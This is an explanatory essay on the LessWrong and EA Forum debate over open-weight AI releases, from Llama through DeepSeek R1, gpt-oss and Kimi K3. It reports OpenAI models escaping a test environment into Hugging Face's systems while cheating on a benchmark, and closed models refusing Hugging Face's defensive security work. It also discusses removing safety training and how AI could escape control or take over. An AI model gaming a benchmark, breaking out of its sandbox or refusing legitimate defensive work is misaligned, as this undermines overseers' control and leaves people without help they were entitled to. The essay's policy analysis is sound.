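# Are open-weight AI releases net positive? The LessWrong and effective-altruist debate from Llama to Kimi

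## What was released, and what the two communities disagree about

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Meta did much to popularise the practice for large language models with its Llama series in 2023, and companies in China, Europe and the United States have followed. Supporters argue that publishing weights spreads the benefits of AI, lets outsiders study the models and keeps a handful of firms from controlling the technology. Critics answer that nobody can take back a published model, and that a sufficiently capable one could help its users kill a great many people or could escape human control.

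Much of this argument has taken place on two websites. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, hosts essays and discussion on reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many people write for both sites. LessWrong also carries the essays that Zvi Mowshowitz writes for *Don't Worry About the Vase*, his newsletter covering AI news at length. These writers are concerned about existential risk, the chance that some event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most of them would therefore care less about offensive chatbot output than about whether publishing weights makes an engineered pandemic more likely, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer stop them.

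### What a download gives

Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes a language model as a set of numerical dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Much of what the model has learned is stored in the dials' settings. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion dials. Anyone who has the file of settings and a comparatively small program to run it has the model.

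The developer of a closed model keeps that file private. Users send text to the developer's servers through a website or a programming interface (API) and get text back. TIME explained in 2024 that this lets companies monitor how people use their models and bar those who abuse them. A company can also filter requests and answers, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on private hardware, where nobody else filters or logs anything. They can also retrain it. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text, which produces a "base model" that will continue any text it is given, and then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The refusals come from adjustments to the same weights as everything else the model does, so a little more training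 can undo them. A person with the weights can also read the values the model computes between question and answer, which a service normally keeps hidden. Some alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, depends on this kind of access.

Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a home computer. At one byte per weight, it would fill 2.8 terabytes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that he expected hosting companies such as Databricks to offer the model to their own customers. A host can monitor its customers much as a developer can, but no host has exclusive control of the model, so a customer turned away by one can try another or buy the hardware to run it.

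Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of that term, has objected since Llama 2. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to provide the weights, the training code and all the training data they can legally share, on terms that leave people free to use and change the system. Volunteers who checked models against the definition found that Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, met it and Llama 2 did not. Meta's licence restricts what people may do with the model and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises as discrimination between users.

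Some LessWrong readers think the complaint about data misses the point, because developers who want to change a model mostly start from the weights too. That is a reasonable argument, but the phrase "open source" has a good reputation because of software, where a competent programmer can read the code and find out what a program will do. Nobody can find out what a model will do by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. "Open weights" describes what Meta releases without implying anything more.

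### From Llama to Kimi

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers whose applications it would approve case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Llama 1 matters to the debate because the leak showed how little an application form protects a model once many people have copies. Guzman (2023) reported that Meta said it would carry on with open research despite the leak.

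US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak that June. Their letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) is a fair early statement of both sides. They granted that open access lets a larger community find and fix weaknesses and keeps a few incumbents from dominating the field. But they reported that Llama would write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT would refuse. They added that a company can update a centralised model when abuse appears. They also asked whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

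Meta dropped the gatekeeping with Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. It made the model free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*) and published a base version without safety training. Releasing open weights at this scale, which could have been called an academic habit a year earlier, was now the product strategy of one of the largest companies in the world.

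Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights, and Meta presented it as the first open model at the frontier, the highest level of capability at the time. Zuckerberg published a manifesto alongside it defending open releases. According to TIME, he argued that governments and large institutions could use models of the same generation to keep small bad actors in check, because they have more computing power. He added that keeping weights secret would not keep them from China, because most technology companies could not stop Chinese spies from stealing them. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI objected that Zuckerberg was responding to the risk of theft by giving the models away, and that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to deploy.

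DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. Critics had focused on Meta because it was the most prominent publisher of weights. After R1, they had to deal with strong open models from a country where protests in San Francisco and American laws have little influence.

OpenAI had kept the weights of its main language models private since GPT-2 in 2019. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, but it continued to sell its most capable systems only as a service. Google does much the same. A developer can therefore publish some models without committing to publish all of them.

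Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests, the model generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell short of Claude Fable 5. Writers who had treated dangerous open models as a later problem found that they had less time than they had thought.

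### The protest at Meta, September 2023

On 19 September 2023 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, invited readers to demonstrate outside Meta's San Francisco office ten days later. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), Elmore asked Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harms its models cause. In a press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore called more broadly for governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, so that it is safe before release. The demonstration went ahead, according to the IEEE Spectrum report in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

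The top comment on the EA Forum was critical and scored higher than the announcement itself. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the opening sentence, in which Elmore called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe". Ngo thought they were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems that people in AI safety worry about, and expected the Llama releases so far to prove net positive "by a significant margin". Ngo thought campaigners should instead target Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might be able to do. Ngo worried that if campaigners call harmless models unsafe now, they will have a record of false alarms when they propose measures against existential risk in five or ten years.

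Elmore would not separate the two, arguing that current models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them and that later releases would be even less safe.

Some of those who planned to attend the protest agreed with Ngo on the facts. Matthew Barnett planned to go despite being "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point, and wrote that the Llama models were not dangerous "right now". But Barnett expected that if Meta kept publishing its models, they would eventually help terrorists, and that a single biological attack would probably cancel all the good the releases had done. Another commenter, Linch, also planned to attend, while being quite unsure whether the protest would do more good than harm.

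Others argued about tactics. Tyler Johnston doubted that the public would notice any difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy, and thought precision could wait until someone was drafting a law. A commenter called Prometheus thought Meta was the wrong company to picket because three rivals were building more powerful systems faster. Elmore conceded one point. The announcement had originally accused Meta of exploiting the good reputation of open source when Llama was not open source. Ngo pointed out that this criticized Meta for being too closed during a protest against its being too open, and Elmore later removed the accusation as too confusing.

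In the LessWrong thread under the same announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a reader asked more bluntly whether "safety" meant stopping chatbots from using slurs or stopping a superintelligence from destroying humanity. The reply was that preventing proliferation might address almost all AI harms, but that the motivating concern was existential risk.

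### The open letter of July 2026

Three years later the dispute had reached the White House. After reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The original 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories.

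Most of the letter is about the economic benefits of cheaper access, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories concede the critics' central point that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that a broad community of researchers will find and fix more faults than any one company could.

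Both camps can cite an incident from that month, reported in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but it doesn't show whether defenders or attackers gain more on balance, because attackers would benefit just as much from models that don't refuse.

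Axios also suggested that a company's business predicts its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed ones. OpenAI and Google do not fit very neatly, since they also sell closed models but signed anyway.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on its website (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which would be just as dangerous whether or not the weights were public. He is less afraid of misuse for cyber or biological attacks and of serious alignment failures. Open weights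 may well increase these risks, because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed instead to keep advanced chips from China, to act against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, here without permission), and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected outright the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if everything went well.

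The two positions are closer than the refusal to sign makes them look. Neither side wants to ban open weights as a category, but they disagree about who has to prove what, and when. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release. Amodei's position is stronger, at least for the most capable models, because a developer who discovers harm after publishing the weights can't withdraw them. But Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If the developer may not publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban applied one model at a time. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part.

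### Three questions

People in this debate often seem to contradict one another when they are answering different questions.

Judging whether a particular model's release was good at the time means comparing its benefits with its marginal risk, the danger it added to what people could already do with other models and tools. For Llama 2 in 2023, Ngo thought the benefits clearly outweighed the marginal risk, and Elmore did not.

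A judgement about a policy of releasing models has to cover every model the developer will go on to train, including those whose abilities nobody can yet foresee. The policy can be bad even if every release so far has done good, because one catastrophe could outweigh all the benefits. Barnett's argument about a biological attack has this form. But judgements about the policy and about past releases are not fully independent, because each release wins users and raises expectations, which makes it harder for the developer to stop. So anyone who approves of the releases so far but rejects the policy has to explain who will end the releases, and on what grounds.

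Someone can think the policy of releasing open weights is dangerous and still not campaign against it. Ngo worried about the movement's credibility, and one LessWrong commenter feared that picketing Meta would make companies with more advanced models look better. Since DeepSeek and Kimi, it has also been unclear whether pressure on American developers changes what people can download or only whose models they download. That question also applies to Mowshowitz, who has accepted particular releases while opposing the policy behind them.

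## Zvi Mowshowitz's argument: accept this release, oppose the policy

When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mowshowitz approved of the release but objected to Meta's plan to keep releasing open-weight models. Six months later, in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), he gave the fullest account of why someone might hold both views.

### The argument

Mowshowitz starts by noting that nobody can recall published weights and that, in his words, "none of our known alignment techniques survive contact with open weights". Once the safeguards are gone, he expects some people to use the model for terrorism or cyberattacks, and others to tell it to free itself or take over the world because they think that would be good, or funny. He says there is always somebody stupid enough to do this.

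The remaining protection is that the model may be too weak to do much harm. In January 2025 Mowshowitz thought every open model, including r1, was still too weak. But developers are working to make their models more capable, and DeepSeek's stated mission is to publish artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A company that publishes every model it trains will eventually publish a dangerous one, unless it notices the danger in time and stops.

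Testing before release is supposed to give that warning. Meta's testers reported that Llama 3.1 gave "insignificant uplift", or very little extra help, to people attempting cyberattacks or chemical or biological attacks. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz (2024) would give that result no weight unless the testers had used a version without safety training, because attackers will have one, and only partial weight if they had. Ideally, testers should also retrain the model and connect it to other software, as its users will. One LessWrong reader had suggested making developers offer each model as a service for a while before publishing it. The reply was that this would be better than nothing, but a trial with the safeguards on would show little about what happens without them.

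Mowshowitz is not persuaded by Zuckerberg's argument that well-equipped defenders can keep attackers in check. Zuckerberg cited Meta's protection of its own social networks. Mowshowitz replies that Meta manages this because it has better tools than the people it is fighting, and that it loses this advantage by giving its best tools away. He grants that the approach could work in theory, but only if defenders stayed ahead indefinitely and were willing to use their lead, and if attack were not too much easier than defence.

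Mowshowitz doesn't want to abolish open models, and says the "world of no open models" that Zuckerberg warns against is a "fever dream". In his view, the central dispute is whether there should be a limit on how capable open models can be at a given time, or whether they should at least follow ordinary safety rules.

### Llama 3.1 and Zuckerberg's pledge

Mowshowitz called the release of Llama 3.1 "directly net good for the world", if one sets aside national security and America's lead in AI. He was more than 99% confident that the model was safe enough in practice. He based this on what people already knew about models of roughly GPT-4's ability, none of which had proved very dangerous, and not on Meta's tests. He added that if he was wrong, it would be better to find out while the damage was still small.

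He had a serious reservation about national security because he expected people to use the largest Llama mainly to train other models, which would help whoever was behind, including Chinese companies. He thought Zuckerberg's claim that China would steal the weights anyway was defeatist. He also thought it supported the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can keep a dangerous model secret, governments should prepare to stop people from building one.

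Zuckerberg's manifesto dismayed Mowshowitz. In an interview that April with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg had seemed strongly committed to open releases, but not without limit, and Mowshowitz had wondered whether they even disagreed much about which capabilities would make a release unwise. He thought everyone sensible was arguing about where to draw the line. By July, Zuckerberg was presenting open source as good for everything, and Mowshowitz read this as a pledge to keep releasing models openly until somebody stopped him. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have called the whole thing net good if Zuckerberg had promised a reasonable policy with a line further off.

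Zuckerberg's speech is part of judging the release because it was evidence of what Meta would do next and put pressure on other companies to do the same. The evidence wasn't very strong, though. Mowshowitz allowed that the speech might not commit Meta to anything, since Zuckerberg had little reason to sound doubtful until he decided to hold something back.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, took a similar position. According to Mowshowitz, Critch had looked forward to Llama 3.1 and praised its release, but warned that publishing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible. Critch hoped to make society robust to whatever open models can do, starting with control over large amounts of computing power, so that a rogue AI could not get enough to be dangerous. Mowshowitz thought this would be much harder than preventing the release of dangerous models, and suspected that it would lead to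 monitoring people's own computers and phones. If he is right, a government that allows dangerous open models to protect freedom may later have to intrude on far more people.

Mowshowitz also rejects Zuckerberg's argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, as it does with Linux, the open-source operating system. People who run Linux want their own machines to be secure, and a machine that is secure for its owner is usually safe for everyone else. But someone running an AI model may want it to do things that are dangerous to others. Outside scrutiny will still find faults, but they won't be fixed in a downloaded copy unless the person who has it wants to fix them.

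### What a release will contain later

DeepSeek made r1, its reasoning model, by training V3 further. The computing for V3 had cost about $6 million, not counting staff, equipment and earlier experiments. DeepSeek did not say what the extra step to r1 cost. Mowshowitz got an estimate of $2–3 million from Anthropic's chatbot Claude and thought it reasonable. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but his argument only requires the cost to be small. The cost can be much lower than Claude's estimate, since researchers at Berkeley made a passable reasoning model with 32 billion weights for $450 at about the same time.

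Mowshowitz's phrase for this is "v3 implies r1". Publishing a base model also lets others cheaply make a reasoning model from it, so a developer who tests only the base model will underestimate what it is releasing.

A LessWrong commenter made the same point about the largest Llama 3.1. By February 2025, people could turn it into a reasoning model by training it on only a thousand worked examples, which nobody could have done when Meta released it in July 2024. The commenter concluded that regulators should judge a release by the computing power used in training and by how well the model predicts text, rather than by what people can get it to do today, because they will learn to get more out of it and the weights will still be available. Another commenter doubted that policymakers would ever adopt text prediction as a measure, and pointed out that a limit on computing power would come too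 late for Llama 3.

This complicates Mowshowitz's verdict on Llama 3.1, because his 99% was based on what people could do with such models in 2024. Later methods made Llama more capable than it was when he assessed it. The added danger was probably still small, since by then r1 was available to everyone and much cheaper to run. An old model can become more capable while its marginal risk falls. The risk is greatest when someone finds a way to get much more out of the best open model and nothing comparable is already public.

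### Who gains when power is spread out

Many supporters of open weights think spreading AI widely is safer than leaving it with a few companies. Mowshowitz agrees only as long as humans are the strongest "optimization processes" on the planet, meaning the things best at steering events towards their goals. He argues that if nobody can control events from the centre, people in general gain power while humans are the strongest, but AIs gain it if they are stronger than humans.

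Mowshowitz argues that competition would leave people with less and less say, even if the AIs are not malicious and nobody intends this. Suppose one of two competing businesses lets its AI make decisions without waiting for human approval. If that business then works faster, the other has to give its AI the same freedom or lose. Over time, the systems that spread are those that are good at getting resources and getting themselves copied.

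This part of the argument is more speculative than the rest, and much of it also applies to closed models, whose developers compete too and sell AI agents to businesses that compete. But a government could order a handful of companies to stop, which it could hardly do with everyone who has downloaded a model's weights.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks the takeover threat from open models is limited. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he points out that nobody knows how to align closed models either, so hobbyists would not be ruining something the big companies had under control. If the companies did learn to align their models, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn everyone and prepare. He worries more about people misusing open models.

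Mowshowitz had already said that any strategy that depends on closed models staying ahead is fragile. Alexander expects the lead to last because it has held for several years. But before Kimi K3, closed models led by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier, according to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mowshowitz cites. A six-month lead also allows less preparation when AI is improving faster, and warning people does not help much unless somebody acts on the warning.

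Still, Mowshowitz told his readers not to panic about r1. He thought it meaningfully raised the risk of a catastrophe, but that people would probably cope. His recommendations hardly changed: more information about what the large developers are training, better security, groundwork for cooperation with China, and alignment research that might be compatible with openness. He admitted that people should be suspicious of anyone whose plan stays the same after a surprise, but said that he had already expected something like r1 and that stronger measures were politically impossible.

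### The dispute over the 2023 bioweapon studies

One objection to Mowshowitz is that open models haven't caused anything terrible. When Llama 3.1 came out, someone asked online whether they had yet had any meaningful bad consequences. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, replied that most of the AI-assisted attacks he had seen used GPT-4, a closed model, because attackers, like other users, want the best model available. He thought Llama 3.1 might be the first open model that some attackers would prefer, since OpenAI can shut down a model customised for malicious use and Meta can't.

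Mowshowitz expected the early releases to be harmless, so their harmlessness neither weakens nor supports his prediction about later models. People need good measurements to know when models become dangerous, and the first attempts to measure the danger for biological weapons were poor.

In 2023, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, removed the safeguards from Llama 2 and asked participants in a short exercise to use it to find out how to obtain a known pandemic virus. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine. A colleague of the researchers, writing in a personal capacity on the EA Forum, complained that the study mixed up two claims. It showed well enough that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards, but not that the model helped people more than the internet already did. The colleague guessed that people without the model would have done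 quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%.

One policy paper about open models relied on such work. In *Propaganda or Science*, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn checked all of its citations on biological risk and found an "illusion of evidence". The best citations were statements from Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest depended on a single experiment without a control group.

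Several commenters answered that 1a3orn had misread the paper, whose authors wanted developers to assess future models and explicitly did not claim that existing ones were too risky to publish. 1a3orn conceded that the distinction deserved more attention, but replied that the authors used it inconsistently, describing dangers that might lie far in the future and then recommending policies to start now. One of the SecureBio researchers accepted that, without a comparison group, the study couldn't show that current models significantly increased the risk, but said the team's main point was about future models.

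1a3orn won the argument about the evidence. Some biosecurity researchers say they know more than they can safely publish. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and 1a3orn reasonably asked for especially careful public reasoning from anyone who wants a law passed based on secret information. This does not refute the prediction about future models. One commenter who favours open source called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument in the long run, since AI is becoming useful for most things. Others, some with training in biology, thought that laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle than knowledge. If so, a model could become an excellent tutor and still add less danger than one would expect from its answers.

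The dispute also affects how far people will trust a position like Mowshowitz's. 1a3orn said that temporary limits would be much less worrying if regulators could be expected to loosen them once tests showed the models to be safe, but thought regulators almost always tighten limits. Someone who accepts today's release but wants to limit future ones has to persuade people like 1a3orn that regulators will not later extend the limit to today's models.

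### From gpt-oss to Kimi K3

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 came much closer to what Mowshowitz had asked of Meta. OpenAI retrained the larger model, trying to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI also checked whether the release would greatly increase what open models could do in biology, and found that existing open models mostly came close to gpt-oss already.

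Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), thought this was the right rule, provided OpenAI would have held the model back if the answers had been different. But he saw a weakness in the comparison with existing models. If each developer may release something slightly more dangerous than the last open model, the small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

He nevertheless called the release a "huge mistake", mainly because Chinese companies could train their own models on gpt-oss's outputs and learn from its methods. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been "High" risk, but thought releasing it made the world safer on balance. Mowshowitz's objection is weaker than it looked at the time because, by his own account, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude, which is closed.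 Keeping weights private makes such copying harder but evidently doesn't prevent it.

By July 2026 his judgement of the direct risk had also changed. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing as his 99% for Llama 3.1, but he was plainly more worried. He found no sign that K3 had safeguards against misuse in biology. It also beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgement in computational biology, something no earlier open model had come close to doing. Three years after the SecureBio study, he still complained that nobody routinely tested open models for biological risk.

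He expected K3 to cause modest trouble at most, because it was not in the class of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that he considers uniquely dangerous because it can carry out cyberattacks by itself and at scale. But he expected an open model to reach that class by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened.

Moonshot first offered K3 only as a service, much as the LessWrong reader had proposed, but released the weights less than two weeks later. Mowshowitz wrote during that period and expected to learn more once bodies such as the AI Security Institute could test the weights, which Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists as a 1.56-terabyte download. But by the time outsiders had the weights, no test result could have stopped the release.

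The industry letter that Microsoft and others signed that month doesn't seem to have persuaded him. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), he discussed it under the heading "People Just Say Yay Open Weights" and titled the next section "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

Yet he was "absolutely not in favor" of banning Chinese open models in the United States. He would consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure, but thought that making American hosts liable for them would only send customers elsewhere. In 2024 he had addressed his argument to Zuckerberg, who could have decided to keep a model private. By 2026 Chinese companies and their government were making that decision. Mowshowitz guessed that the government would allow open releases for as long as they were useful and then clamp down hard, as it had during the Covid pandemic. If it waits until a published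 model has done serious damage, it can stop the next release, but people everywhere will already have copies of the model that did the damage.

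## Do open models help alignment research more than they speed up capabilities?

Some writers think that what alignment researchers learn from open weights could justify a release that also helps criminals. Critics answer that open weights also help capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. D0TheMath, a LessWrong user, suggested comparing how much sooner a release lets people solve alignment with how much sooner it brings disaster. By this measure, a release that brings the solution forward by six months and disaster forward by two gains four months. He complained that nobody seemed to have such estimates, even in private, and that people go by "vibes" instead.

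### What researchers can do with the weights

Greenblatt (2025) writes in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that open weights help researchers outside the AI companies by letting them look inside the model, retrain it however they like and study a version that doesn't refuse requests.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict what comes next. A researcher with the weights can record the activations and look for patterns that go with, say, a false answer. They can then alter a pattern partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes, which helps show whether the pattern caused the answer or merely accompanied it. This work on models' inner workings is called interpretability. In *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an EA Forum writer called open source key to progress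 in interpretability, but expected attackers to outpace defenders in the long run.

Retraining lets researchers give a model a bad behavior on purpose and test whether their methods can find or remove it. Removing a model's refusals helps them measure what it can do, because a model that refuses a question about viruses may or may not be able to answer it.

Some of this is possible without the weights. Several companies sell a service that retrains their closed models on examples the customer supplies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies of how retraining undoes safeguards used such services. But the company can reject a customer's examples, and the model's activations stay hidden. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit of open weights would be "substantially lower" if companies gave safety researchers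 better access. So part of the case for open weights depends on closed companies restricting access, which they could change without releasing their weights.

Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. In one of their examples, the interpretability company Goodfire trained tools in 2025 to pick out concepts in R1's activations, which required access to the model's weights.

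In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and others filtered material related to biological risks out of training data before training began, to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the resulting models knew significantly less about the subject, though the filter also removed many harmless documents. Removing knowledge after a model has learned it is hard, so researchers who want to test this method have to train models themselves. For them, published data and training code matter more than published weights.

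These examples show that outsiders learn things from open weights. This reduces the risk of a catastrophe only if the companies building the most capable models apply what the outsiders learn and would not have found it soon anyway. Greenblatt thinks the benefit is large enough to outweigh a great many expected deaths from bioweapons, but says he hasn't fully justified this, because it depends on "tricky quantitative questions" about what the extra research is worth.

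### Small models and large ones

One commenter told Greenblatt in 2025 that he overestimated the value of large models. As far as the commenter could see, the AI safety community had "barely used" the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Researchers worked instead with an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and with QwQ, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

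Cost is the likely reason. At one byte per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. R1, with 671 billion weights, is more than 80 times as large as that model, and Kimi K3 is 350 times as large. Retraining a model takes several times more memory than running it, because the computer has to store the planned adjustment to each weight as well as the weight itself.

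The commenter concluded that releasing the weights of the best small model and releasing those of the best model of any size are separate decisions. Small models will become able to help bioterrorists somewhat later than large ones, and until then, releasing small models could give the world most of the benefits of openness. Developers could also filter virology, or even all of biology, out of a small model's training data without losing many customers, since customers prefer the large model.

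Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain and saw a "substantial chance" that further open models would basically not matter for safety. But he replied that people did use Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, and he predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones. The thread also contains a prediction that large open models will become more useful to researchers as the free software for handling them improves.

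The commenter had looked for research using the large models and found little, which is weaker evidence than a systematic count, and Goodfire did use R1. But the objection seems right that most of the benefit at the time came from small models. Supporters of open weights therefore can't justify publishing a model like Kimi K3 by pointing to the usefulness of an 8-billion-weight model. They would have to show what researchers can learn only from the large one. One good answer may be that researchers can't learn much about catching a model that plans deceptions well by studying one too weak to plan them.

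Greenblatt also said that 70-billion-parameter models can come "pretty close to the current frontier". This supports his argument that researchers will have strong models they can afford to study, but it also means that a small model isn't necessarily safe. A developer that keeps only its largest model private may still release a smaller one that can do nearly as much.

### Does publishing weights bring AGI closer?

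In 2024 D0TheMath asked on LessWrong whether publishing weights hastens AGI. He thought the releases of Llama and of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, hadn't hastened it at all. As far as he knew, neither Meta nor xAI had an especially interesting insight into the design or training of models, so their rivals had nothing to learn from the weights.

This claim is about two developers who were behind the leaders, and it wouldn't apply to a company that had made a real discovery. Greenblatt thinks a release is harmful if it reveals a substantial advance that the main competitors don't already know. Competitors might see the advance in the model's design, or work out what data the developer used from the probabilities the model assigns to different texts. He gives this concern little weight at present because most AI companies leak their methods anyway.

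D0TheMath also argued more generally that weights, as the end product of training, should be more useful to safety researchers, who mostly want to verify the properties of an existing model, than to capabilities researchers, who want to know how to train a better one. Another commenter added that safety research is much more neglected, so it has more easy discoveries left. D0TheMath said that much of the safety research he was excited about used open models, but acknowledged that he might know safety research better than capabilities research.

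The best counterexample in the thread was Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022. One commenter pointed out that it had never been the most advanced model of its kind, yet its users had produced an "explosion" of new techniques. These included ControlNet, which lets people set the pose or outline of a picture, and ways of merging several models into one. Another commenter had heard that Stable Diffusion also led to LoRA, a method of retraining that needs little computing power, but researchers at Microsoft had already published LoRA for language models in 2021. Stable Diffusion's users did a lot to refine it. ControlNet is a sound example because its inventors built it on Stable Diffusion's weights.

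D0TheMath doubted that language models would follow the same course. He thought the gain from merging them was essentially zero, and that even without open weights, people would have made all the useful progress on AI agents through paid services. The commenter conceded that progress with open language models had been "relatively tame so far" but saw no fundamental reason it would stay that way.

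Another commenter thought open weights could matter a great deal if AGI is close and mostly requires better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Letting far more people experiment cheaply would then bring AGI nearer. The commenter believed that Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, held this view. D0TheMath found it unlikely. Even if it is true, people can also build scaffolding around a closed model, so a release adds only the experiments they couldn't have afforded or the company wouldn't have allowed.

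D0TheMath's distinction between training models and verifying them has held up less well than his verdict on Llama. Capabilities researchers now do much of their work on finished models, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. A benchmark called PostTrainBench measures how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reported that a system called Locus had scored 44.7% on it, and that Locus also beat the human baseline when given huge amounts of computing power. Locus's maker, the start-up Intology, wants to automate research and development. This is capabilities research that begins with downloaded weights, but a large AI company could run the same experiments on its own private models, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much later the progress would have come without open ones.

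The evidence for acceleration therefore has the same gap as the evidence for the research benefit. Outsiders with access to weights do invent techniques, but nobody in the thread tried to show that the leading companies adopted them and built stronger models sooner as a result.

### Hype, revenue and investment

Releases may also change how much money goes into AI. One commenter in D0TheMath's thread expected more research on open models to produce more profitable applications, which would attract investment and bring AGI sooner. Another thought such indirect effects were small and might even be good on balance, because a steady supply of new products could make progress more gradual. The second commenter believed that, for now, the benefit to safety research "probably outweighs all those concerns."

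An EA Forum commenter described the opposite effect during the 2023 argument over the protest at Meta. Open models could lower the income of leading companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose customers could switch to a free model. The commenter listed this as an advantage, along with better material for alignment researchers. The disadvantages included better experiments for capabilities researchers and faster code for training and running models. The commenter also thought that open models might help AI start-ups succeed and so draw more money into research, but called this "a stretch".

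Greenblatt mentions the loss of revenue only in a footnote, as a "more speculative" way open models could slow capabilities. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed in July 2026 that open models deter investment. If he is right, people who want to slow AI down have a reason to welcome open releases.

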